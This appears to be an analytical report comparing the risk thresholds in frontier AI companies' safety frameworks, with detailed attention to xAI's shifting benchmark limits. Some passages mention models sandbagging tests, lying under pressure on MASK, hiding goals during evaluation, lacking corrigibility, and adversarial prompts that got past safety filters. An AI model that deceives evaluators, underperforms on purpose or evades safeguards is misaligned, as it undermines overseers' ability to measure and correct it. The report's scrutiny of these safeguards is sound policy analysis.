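Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI repeated its biological and chemical thresholds almost word for word in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using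 the old levels to classify a model. For the other four companies, the wording below is what METR recorded in December 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline in the threshold | Degree of help | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | None | "significantly help" | Keep current protections or better |
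| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Extend those protections to more kinds of use; advise policymakers |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Safeguards before release, and security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no one if the model does all the work | None | "enable" a "highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
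| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Adds "expected harm at severe scale" | Security and deployment measures |
| Microsoft, high | Experts (new weapon) or people with a science education (known weapon) | None | "meaningful uplift" | Mitigations suited to the level |
| Microsoft, critical | Experts (highly dangerous new weapon) or low-skilled people (known weapon) | None | "meaningful uplift" for experts; "significantly lowers the barriers" for others | Mitigations suited to the level |
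| Meta, critical | From small, low-skilled cells to groups with extensive resources | What is possible without the model | "uniquely enable" | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate the risk |

The companies broadly agree about whom they fear and describe these people fairly precisely. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a researcher would know whom to recruit for a study. Anthropic's footnotes to its novel-weapons threshold are more detailed. They describe a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model that replaces a specialist who is one of perhaps a few hundred in the world.

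The baselines differ more. OpenAI and Anthropic tie some of theirs to a past year, which avoids the creeping baseline that Raman and colleagues warned about. But a past year is awkward to test against because AI tools are now widely available to volunteers. In an invented example, volunteers limited to 2021 tools complete a task 20 per cent of the time, volunteers with today's free chatbots 27 per cent, and volunteers with the new model 30 per cent. The new model adds 10 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools, but 3 compared with today's chatbots. Anthropic's known-weapons threshold doesn't specify which comparison to make.

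Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on vague words. OpenAI and Microsoft use "meaningful" and Anthropic uses "significantly", and none of them quantifies the word in its thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't define how much a model must contribute to that harm. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the High threshold could refer to a model that enables 0.01 per cent of novices to make a weapon, or to one that enables all of them.

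OpenAI's 2026 document adds examples, which help only a little. It renames High as Tier 2 and illustrates it with advice that resembles talking to a subject expert and leads to "accurate and successful troubleshooting". But Tier 1, the harmless end of the scale, covers minor help or help to experts, and its examples include a model that troubleshoots common failures without prompting and gives step-by-step instructions with specific parameters. An evaluator who watched a model fix a failed laboratory procedure would therefore have to judge who else could have used the advice and how much it helped.

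Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and defines each level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need for one of them. The level for weapons covers help that results in additional "expected harm at severe scale". This is close to a risk threshold without a number, and it can be read in two ways. Suppose a model adds a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The model has crossed the threshold if any added expectation of a severe event counts. It probably has not if the added expected harm must itself be severe, because it adds one expected death a year.

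Microsoft's four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical) leave a gap. Medium covers "some assistance" with a known weapon to a PhD-level expert, while high covers "meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science education. Slight help to the less expert person fits neither level, nor does it fit low, which covers only models that repeat public information or do not respond to dangerous questions. Including models that do not respond mixes capability with safeguards, since a model that refuses may still be able to answer. Microsoft's commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing should reduce this problem, provided that testers get past the refusals.

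Amazon's critical capability thresholds cover capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks". When evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, the development team must apply "appropriate safeguards". The word "demonstrate" means that an inconclusive test does not trigger this requirement.

### Meta's approach: start from the catastrophe

Meta starts with the outcomes it wants to prevent. It lists three for chemical and biological weapons: the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill, the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled groups, and the development of high-impact weapons with new capabilities. For each outcome, it describes threat scenarios that could be enough to cause it. In one, small cells without much skill can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". Meta then judges how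 far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. It promises to stop development if the model reaches the critical level and the company can't mitigate the risk.

This ties each threshold to a harm that readers can picture, and it discourages a company from tracking a capability just because a test for it exists. OpenAI says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

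The word "uniquely" weakens Meta's critical threshold. If a group has a 1 per cent chance of completing a scenario without the model and a 50 per cent chance with it, the model makes success fifty times as likely. On a literal reading, though, it doesn't uniquely enable the attack, because the group could succeed without it. Meta's moderate and high levels, which depend on the amount of uplift, would presumably cover such a model, but the promise to stop development applies to the critical level. The literal reading also means that if a rival releases an equally dangerous model, neither model is unique, and both could fall below the threshold unless Meta fixes its comparison at a date before either existed.

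### One result, two evaluators

One way to test a threshold written in words is to give two competent people the same evidence and see whether they reach the same verdict. Suppose a company recruits 100 volunteers with basic biology training and gives them a harmless laboratory task that stands in for one stage of making a known pathogen. Ten of the 50 volunteers without the model succeed (20 per cent), compared with 15 of the 50 with it (30 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about −7 to +27 percentage points, so the model may have helped a great deal or not at all.

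A cautious evaluator and a sceptical one could describe even the size of the effect differently. The model raised novices' success rate from 20 to 30 per cent, which is a gain of 10 percentage points, or an increase of half. If experts succeed 80 per cent of the time, the model also closed a sixth of the gap between novices and experts.

| Threshold | Cautious evaluator | Sceptical evaluator | Same verdict? |
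|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | Crossed: raising success by half is significant help | Not crossed: the gain could be chance, and the task doesn't cover deploying a weapon | No |
| OpenAI, High | Crossed: five more novices succeeded | Not crossed: 70 per cent still failed | No |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Crossed: any extra chance of a mass-casualty attack adds expected harm | Not crossed: one laboratory task can't establish severe harm | No |
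| Microsoft, high | Crossed: the uplift is meaningful | Not crossed, though no lower level quite fits | No |
| Amazon, critical | Not crossed: the study demonstrates nothing | Not crossed | Probably |
| Meta, critical | Not crossed: 30 per cent isn't consistent success | Not crossed | Yes |

The two evaluators would also agree about the novel-weapons thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI, since a task for novices with a known pathogen reveals little about whether a model has reached either one. Evaluators generally agree when a result is far from the threshold, so a model that raised success from 20 to 95 per cent would worry both of them. They disagree about results in between, and a developer whose models improve gradually will probably have to decide such a case before it sees a clear one.

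A bigger study would settle only part of the dispute. With 150 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from just above zero to about 20 points. The sceptic would have to concede that the model helps, but could still deny that 10 points is "meaningful". More data can't settle that, because the company hasn't defined the word. The 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues suggest may be too high or too low, but both evaluators could see that the measured average is below it.

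They might also disagree about the task. Many assessments assume that would-be attackers lack *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn through laboratory work and find hard to write down. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, challenge this assumption with the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They warn that assessments relying on tacit knowledge and on inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. An evaluator who agrees with them will take a model's written advice much more seriously than one who thinks a lack of practical skill will stop most attackers.

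The two evaluators would agree, without defining anything, if they treated a threshold as crossed whenever the evidence can't rule that out. Both would admit that an interval reaching +27 points doesn't rule out substantial help. OpenAI writes that it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", but it presents this as an example of past practice and doesn't promise to repeat it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices.

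OpenAI used the same reasoning for cyberattacks in 2026. It first concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its Astra model. After gathering more evidence, it announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. The first conclusion turned out to be a useful warning. Under Amazon's wording, a company could have waited for the second conclusion before acting.

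### The case for words

Microsoft gives the plainest defence of verbal thresholds, arguing that they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of AI risk is still "nascent and evolving". This is reasonable because the field's tests go out of date so quickly. A company that wrote a particular test score into its framework in 2023 might now be bound to a test that every new model passes or that measures the wrong skill.

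Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, the company replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In version 3.4, Anthropic still holds that it can't specify in great detail in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

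A threshold written in words also lets a company weigh evidence that no single test captures. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold, but it makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", so it can consider whether a test was sound, what expert red-teamers achieved, and whether a model might have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

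More precise wording has a drawback too. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold, which now concerns models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this leaves out other ways a model could help produce such weapons. A vaguer phrase would have included them. The revised threshold is easier to apply to the danger Anthropic had in mind but more likely to miss others.

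Flexible thresholds are a problem because the company itself decides how to apply them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. These people know the models best, but they also know how a delay would hurt the company. A company can use its flexibility to act on a worrying hint or, if it is in a hurry, to explain the hint away, and outsiders would struggle to tell a careful judgment from a hurried one.

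Recent decisions show that applying a threshold can depend heavily on judgement. MCNAIR independently reviewed the evidence behind Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had not crossed the novel-weapons threshold. It found that most of the case depended on red-teaming exercises in which the models failed to provide strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. This evidence is relevant and probably better than a multiple-choice test, but readers have to trust the experts' impressions.

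The evidence was even thinner for a threshold on automating AI research. Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer distinguish one model from the next. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company could still apply the verbal threshold after the tests stopped being useful, as defenders of such thresholds would hope, but only by relying mainly on its employees' opinions.

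British nuclear operators' duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" is no clearer than "meaningful", but they also have a regulator and a numerical upper limit on risk. Anthropic thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers' safety arguments were adequate, since developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The argument for thresholds written in words is much stronger when someone other than the company applies them.

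### The words against the pledge

Signatories promised in Seoul that it would be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, but they didn't specify who should be able to do so. If the company's own verdict is enough, all six companies probably meet the commitment, since each has a process for reaching one. If an informed outsider should be able to reach the same verdict from the published wording and the test results, the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft don't meet it for results like the one above. Meta's critical level does better, but it is very hard to reach. The second reading suits a public pledge better, because nobody else can hold a company to a limit that only the company can apply.

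Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of what an outsider would need to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic commits to a risk report every three to six months that discusses whether it believes it has crossed its thresholds, and its oversight trust can request an outside review. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major releases and, in some cases, to seek independent testing when it is "available and feasible". These promises let outsiders check a company's reasoning even where its threshold is too vague to check directly.

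The signatories also promised to explain how they decided on their thresholds, and they have done better on this promise. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, tests can measure the capability, the harm is severe, existing tools could not already cause it, and the harm is immediate or cannot be remedied. OpenAI used these criteria to keep biological weapons on its list and remove persuasion. Google DeepMind explains that it starts from paths to harm, and Meta that it starts from outcomes. Meta's scenarios also come closest to the specific examples of intolerable situations that signatories promised to give. But the companies explain only which capabilities are dangerous, not why "meaningful" help is too much when a little less is acceptable, which is the part of the decision most like setting a limit on risk.

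Companies also describe in words how they will respond when a threshold is crossed. OpenAI may release a model at the High level once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic is more concrete about known weapons, promising to maintain a set of protections it calls ASL-3, which includes classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), controls on who may bypass them, red-teaming and measures against theft of the model. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this commitment applies whatever Anthropic's competitors do. An outsider can check whether these protections exist, but Anthropic is less firm about whether they will be enough. The policy's tougher standard is a strong argument that users won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but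 offers no guarantee, and presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

OpenAI and Meta make the firmest promises, which are to stop development at their respective Critical levels. Both promises include a condition that the company controls. Meta stops only if it judges that it can't mitigate the risk. OpenAI stops until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

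## What do the thresholds written in numbers measure?

A numerical threshold should prevent disputes over what a word like "meaningful" means, since any two evaluators can agree that 43 is more than 30. The companies' frameworks contain many numbers, but none is a risk threshold, because none sets an acceptable probability for a stated harm.

| Published figure | Company | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
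| More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | xAI (February and August 2025) | Size of a harm |
| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | OpenAI (April 2025) | Size of a harm |
| Over 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench | Magic | Programming skill |
| Lies on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in the MASK test | xAI (August and December 2025) | Honesty under pressure |
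| Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | xAI (August and December 2025) | How often safeguards fail in a test |
| A new generation of model in one fifth of the time it took in 2024 | OpenAI (April 2025) | Speed of AI research |
| Ratings for likelihood, severity and observability | NVIDIA | Priority of a hazard |
| Three months, or a sixfold gain in performance | Naver | When to test again |

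### Deaths and dollars

xAI's severity figure is much lower than OpenAI's. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would be 20 times over xAI's figure and well short of OpenAI's. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would also count for xAI and not for OpenAI.

The two companies also weigh money against lives differently. Dividing xAI's $1 billion by its 100 deaths gives $10 million per death. OpenAI's figures are vaguer, but $200 billion and 2,000 casualties, about the lowest numbers that fit its wording, give $100 million for each person killed or gravely injured. If each company considers its two figures equally serious, OpenAI equates one casualty with about ten times as much financial damage as xAI does. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation has recently valued preventing a death at around $13 million when weighing the cost of safety rules. Neither company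 explains its ratio, and both may have picked round numbers. Even so, a high ratio leaves many cyberattacks outside a framework, because they tend to cause financial losses rather than deaths.

A risk threshold combines severity with probability, and xAI gives a number only for severity. Its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) focuses on requests to its Grok models that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of harm on this scale. A company could set the cutoff for "non-trivial" at a 1-in-100 chance or a 1-in-a-million chance.

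xAI also applies the phrase to single requests, not to a model's total effect. Suppose that users make 10,000 dangerous requests a year, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Most people would call each chance trivial, yet together they amount to a chance of nearly 10 per cent a year.

### Speed, ratings and calendars

OpenAI's one-fifth figure is part of its Critical threshold for AI systems that improve themselves. A model crosses the threshold if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example), and this pace is sustained for several months. OpenAI would therefore confirm the crossing only after months of very fast progress, and it calls this a lagging indicator. It also gives an earlier sign that has no number, a "superhuman" research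 agent.

Anthropic used a similar threshold in version 2.2 of its policy, since replaced: two average years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, within a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown about 35-fold a year, so the threshold meant growth of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year. Google DeepMind also had a "2x" figure for the pace of progress but later deleted it.

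Fast progress is a reasonable concern because safety testing may not keep up with it. But whether a fivefold speed-up is harmless or disastrous could depend on how careful the company is. To turn the speed-up into a risk threshold, OpenAI would need to estimate how much it raises the chance of a particular harm. The measurement is also loose, because OpenAI decides what counts as a generation. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers were still asking OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable.

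NVIDIA's formula looks most like a calculation of risk. It rates a hazard for likelihood, severity and observability, which is how easily someone would notice the hazard. Engineers have long used scores of this kind to decide which faults to fix first. As an invented example, suppose each rating runs from 1 to 5 and the score is their product. A very unlikely catastrophe might get 1 × 5 × 4, and a common nuisance that is harder to notice might get 4 × 1 × 5. Both score 20, and nobody could work back from that to a probability or a number of deaths. The FAA avoids this problem by giving each class of severity its own maximum probability per flight hour.

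Naver's figures determine when it tests its systems. The company aims to evaluate them every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. A sixfold gain is an odd trigger for most tests, because a model that already scores 20 per cent can't improve sixfold on a scale that stops at 100. Naver suggests using the amount of computing power as an indicator instead, which can grow sixfold. Regular testing is useful, but Naver's staff still need a limit to compare the results with.

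### xAI's draft and its unfilled blanks

xAI has gone further with test scores than any other signatory, and the history of its framework is the best evidence of how they work as thresholds. xAI first posted its draft on 10 February 2025, the opening day of the Paris summit, and posted it again ten days later. It listed six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) for dangerous knowledge and skill, and MASK for honesty. Next to each, xAI wrote "X%" followed by an example in brackets, such as "e.g. 15%". It said that it would choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds in a later version, which it planned to release within three months.

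The draft also gave example limits on a model's values. One was that a model's preferences should not correlate at all with gaining coercive power over others. Another was a minimum score of 0.2 for "corrigibility", meaning willingness to let people modify its values.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 before it had finished the framework and, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported, without a system card, the document in which developers usually publish safety results. The scores came out on 20 August in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The table compares them with the draft's examples and with later results from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

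| Benchmark | Draft's example limit (%) | Comparison score in the draft (%) | Grok 4 (%) | Grok 4.20, April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 30 | Leading model, 35 | 43 | 53 |
| WMDP-Cyber: multiple-choice questions on hacking | 50 | GPT-4, 55.3 | 79 | 91 |
| WMDP-Bio: multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65 | GPT-4, 82.2 | 87 | 91 |
| VCT: practical virology | 15 | Expert virologists, 22.1 | 60 | 54 |
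| BioLP-bench: finding errors in laboratory protocols | 20 | Experts, 38.4 | 47 | Not reported |
| ProtocolQA: repairing laboratory protocols | 50 | Experts, 79 | 76 | 79 |
| MASK: lying under pressure | Under 50 | None | 43 | 27 (modified test) |

(The Grok 4 scores are for the version sold to businesses. Its VCT score covers only the questions without images, and xAI published its ProtocolQA score in November 2025.)

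Grok 4 exceeded both of the draft's example limits for cyberattacks, by 13 points on Cybench and 29 on WMDP-Cyber. It also exceeded all four example limits for biology and met only the one for honesty.

That was not a breach, because xAI had never adopted the examples and had limited the draft to models "not currently in development". According to a later xAI disclosure, Grok 4 began training around September 2024, about five months before the draft appeared, so the draft would not have applied to it even if xAI had filled in the blanks.

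It is also unclear what the limits were supposed to measure. In the draft, xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's benchmark performance stayed within the limits, which suggests that it meant to test Grok with safeguards on and count refusals as wrong answers. That would explain why some limits were below what GPT-4, a 2023 model, had already scored. But xAI tested Grok 4 with safeguards off, as is standard for measuring what a model can do, so those scores may not be comparable with the limits.

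The safeguarded reading also has a weakness, because a low score from a model that refuses test questions doesn't show how hard its safeguards are to get past. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that this is the crucial question once a model has dangerous abilities.

### What the final version kept

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) also appeared on 20 August, six months after the draft. Descriptions of it conflict. AI Lab Watch writes that the biggest change was the loss of the draft's evaluation thresholds, while xAI itself writes that the framework "outlines the quantitative thresholds" it may use. Both are partly right. xAI removed every limit on dangerous knowledge and skill, and the limits on what a model values. It still listed VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench as tests it would run, but no score on them now had a stated meaning.

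Three figures remained. One was the severity figure of 100 deaths or $1 billion. The other two were "risk acceptance criteria" for deploying a model:

- it must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio;
- it must lie on fewer than 1 in 2 questions on MASK.

xAI promised to add more. It also dropped the sentence that made safeguards adequate only if a model stayed within the thresholds. In its place, xAI wrote that the need for some safeguards "may depend" on benchmark results.

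Replacing a limit on skill with a limit on answers makes some sense for biology. xAI accepted that Grok 4 had expert-level abilities in that field and relied on filters to keep users from exploiting them, so a further limit on skill would have added little. xAI had no such filters for hacking. It relied on Grok's general training to refuse criminal requests and on outside tests that, it said, showed its models were still less skilled than a human professional. The first version of the Grok 4 model card named the UK AI Security Institute as a tester. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change, but kept the claim about the test results.

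The public record doesn't show why xAI dropped the cyber limits. xAI may have decided that the tests had become too easy to be informative, or it may not have wanted a limit that a model already on sale had exceeded. If xAI had published its reason, as the pledge requires for changes of approach, outsiders could have judged it.

### One in twenty answers

xAI comes closest to a probability with its answer rate, which is the probability that a model answers a forbidden question in a test. How that rate relates to harm depends on what users do next. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the question. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-20 chance of an answer, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 64 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and that can make things worse, because someone who finds a wording that defeats the safeguards can reuse it for every question.

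xAI didn't specify whether the limit applies to plain questions or also to attempts to trick the model. The closest published figures are in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November. The filter that screens users' questions missed 3 per cent of plain restricted queries about biology and none about chemistry. When testers added text designed to fool it, it missed 20 per cent and 12 per cent. On plain questions, the filter alone meets the limit. Under attack, it lets through up to four times as many as the limit allows, although the model behind it may still refuse some of them.

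A test can also be wrong without anyone outside the company noticing. xAI disclosed in the same card that its earlier results for refusing harmful requests came from English prompts only, because of a settings error. AI Lab Watch had already found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for how to make the nerve agent sarin about a week after xAI published near-perfect refusal rates for the model.

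The limit also covers a narrow set of questions. Grok 4.20 answered almost no harmful requests in ordinary chat. But xAI had set no limit for AgentHarm, a test in which a model can act on malicious tasks such as fraud, and Grok 4.20 failed to refuse 30 per cent of the time on that test.

### One lie in two

MASK tests honesty with 1,000 questions. In one, a model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks it whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model the same question without the role. If those answers show a consistent belief and the model contradicts it under pressure in the role, the testers count a lie.

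xAI uses the result as its limit for loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The connection is weak. AI Lab Watch points out that MASK measures whether a model puts its instructions ahead of the truth, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model that was hiding such goals would have every reason to behave honestly in a test. Nor does the rest of the score consist of honest answers, since it includes evasions and refusals. An earlier model, Grok 2, lied on 63 per cent of the questions and was honest on only 14 per cent. A model that lied 49 per cent of the time and dodged everything else would meet the limit.

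xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) came out on 26 August, six days after the framework. The model, designed for programming, lied on 71.9 per cent of the questions. xAI released it anyway. It explained that people would use the model mainly for coding and that its dangerous skills were weaker than Grok 4's, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". These may be decent reasons for not worrying much about the model, but the framework made no exception for coding models or weak ones. xAI didn't mention that it had passed its own limit.

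Grok 4.1 was barely under the 50 per cent limit. It lied on 49 per cent of the questions when it reasoned before answering and 46 per cent when it didn't. With 1,000 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 49 per cent runs from about 46 to 52, so xAI could not be confident that the true rate was below the limit. The framework doesn't specify whether the measured rate or the upper end of the interval must be below the limit.

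Later scores look far better. Grok 4.20 lied on 27 per cent, and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.9 per cent. But xAI had modified the test for Grok 4.20, and for Grok 4.6 it stopped counting answers in which the model was obviously playing a role. That change is sensible, given questions like the one about the mammoths, but it means nobody can tell from the published figures how much of the fall comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient marking.

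### From numbers back to words

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced the August text on 30 December. xAI kept both acceptance criteria but exchanged its severity figure for the one in a new Californian law, which covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. This works out at $20 million per casualty. The probability stayed in words, with the law's "foreseeable and material risk" in place of "foreseeable and non-trivial".

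xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect six months later, on 30 June 2026, no longer includes a death toll, sum of money, answer rate, MASK limit or benchmark score. xAI now promises to release a model only if its risks are "acceptable". It will estimate the probability and severity of each harm, review "risk tiers" and add a safety margin, but it doesn't state the tiers, the margin or the acceptable level. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", much like OpenAI's holistic judgment.

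| Version | Severity figure | Limits on dangerous skill | Answer-rate limit | MASK limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Six, as examples | None | Under 50%, as an example |
| August 2025 | 100 deaths or $1 billion | None | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 |
| December 2025 | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 2 |
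| June 2026 | None | None | None | None |

xAI probably didn't drop the last two limits to spare its newest model. In its August 2026 card, it reports that Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous query in its biology and chemistry tests, so the model would probably have passed the old criteria, at least on the revised tests. The loss is to outsiders. In the same card, xAI writes that Grok 4.6 scores below the framework's "safety thresholds" on dangerous knowledge, and cites the June framework as the place that defines them. That framework gives no figures. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 per cent on VCT, more than four times the draft's example limit, and a reader can't find out what score would have been too high.

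xAI's explanations for hacking have changed as well. In August 2025 it compared its models with human professionals. In April 2026 it argued that Grok 4.20 did not substantially increase the risk because its Cybench score didn't exceed "the current frontier of capabilities", which is a comparison with rival models. This is the rising baseline that Raman and colleagues warn about. By June, xAI was writing that frontier models could already give attackers "meaningful uplift". By then, it had no published limit to set against that statement.

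### What a test score can and can't show

The case of Grok Code Fast 1 also shows that outsiders can easily check a benchmark threshold. A blogger needed only two published numbers, 71.9 and 50, to establish that xAI had missed its own target. No outsider could show as easily that a model had given novices "meaningful" help. MASK and most of the draft's other benchmarks are public, so anyone with access to a model can try to repeat the test. They are also cheap enough to run on every new version, and a company that sets the pass mark beforehand can't change it after seeing the result without someone noticing. xAI's 1-in-20 limit is harder for outsiders to check because the questions are private. This is understandable, since a list of the most dangerous questions in biology would itself be a hazard.

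Magic's trigger is the simplest benchmark threshold in any of the frameworks: a score of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. When Magic wrote the policy, the best public models scored just under that. In June 2026, Microsoft AI (2026) reported a score of 87.7 per cent for MAI-Thinking-1, which it ranks among the strongest models of similar size but not among the strongest overall. The benchmark's maintainers keep adding new problems, so scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable. Still, passing 50 per cent is now ordinary, and there is little room above 87.7 per cent to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. This problem, called *saturation*, also affects several of the draft's benchmarks. For example, Grok 4.20 scored 91 per cent on both WMDP tests in the table.

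A company could respond by raising the pass mark or switching to a harder test. Both are reasonable, but they mean deciding again every year or so how much is too much, usually when the company has a new model to release.

Even a fresh benchmark has only a loose connection to harm. Skill at contest programming is somewhat relevant to hacking and automating AI research, but almost irrelevant to pathogens. A small model trained only on biology could fail every LiveCodeBench problem and still be dangerous. Scores on more relevant tests are also hard to translate into risk. If a model's VCT score rises from 30 to 60 per cent, a company would still need to know how much this raises an attacker's chance of success. Uplift studies on models with different scores could help estimate this. xAI offers no way to convert scores into risk, and it noted in the Grok 4 card that a high score means a greater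 ability to enable weapons development, "not necessarily increased risk".

Developers can also improve a score without making a model safer. Public test questions leak into training data, and a company with a target has a reason to train for the test. xAI found that Grok 4 lied much less often on MASK when its *system prompt*, the standing text a model receives before each conversation, included an instruction to be honest. The instruction improves the product but doesn't change the underlying model, and anyone who stole the model could run it without the instruction.

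A threshold also needs a consequence, and the signatories promised in Seoul to set out what they would do if a model crossed one. xAI called its two limits criteria for deployment, which implies that it should not release a model that fails them. But it described no procedure for a failure and named nobody who had to act on one. It also allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks shown by a particular benchmark. When Grok Code Fast 1 failed, xAI released it anyway and gave its reasons in the model card.

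Magic promises that if one of its models scores above 50 per cent at the end of a training run, the company will add a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and plans for safeguards, to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. This makes a crude test easier to defend, because a false alarm would lead to some extra testing, not an abandoned model. But the threshold only marks the point at which Magic would start working out what is too dangerous, which it would define in the later policy.

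## How did outside raters and civil society judge the thresholds?

Several organisations outside the industry read the same frameworks and graded the companies. Those that looked closely at the thresholds found most thresholds too vague. The graders disagree about which companies did best, mainly because some graded only the text of a framework and others also graded how the company behaves.

### The grades

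The Midas Project published its grades on 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris deadline. It checked the sixteen original signatories against every component of the Seoul pledge and found that ten had failed at least one. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The group considered every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but it credited several companies with addressing dangers that safety experts had warned about, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their developers.

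Counting only complete successes is a harsh test, because a company that missed one component fails along with one that published nothing. Meta announced its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline, but is among the ten that failed, as is Mistral, which had no framework. The count also excludes later work, since xAI had published only a draft by then and several other companies finished their frameworks afterwards.

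In SaferAI's much more detailed study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, where 0 means that the framework doesn't mention the subject and 100 means that it could hardly do better. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them (which includes setting thresholds), treating them, and governance. Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 scores.

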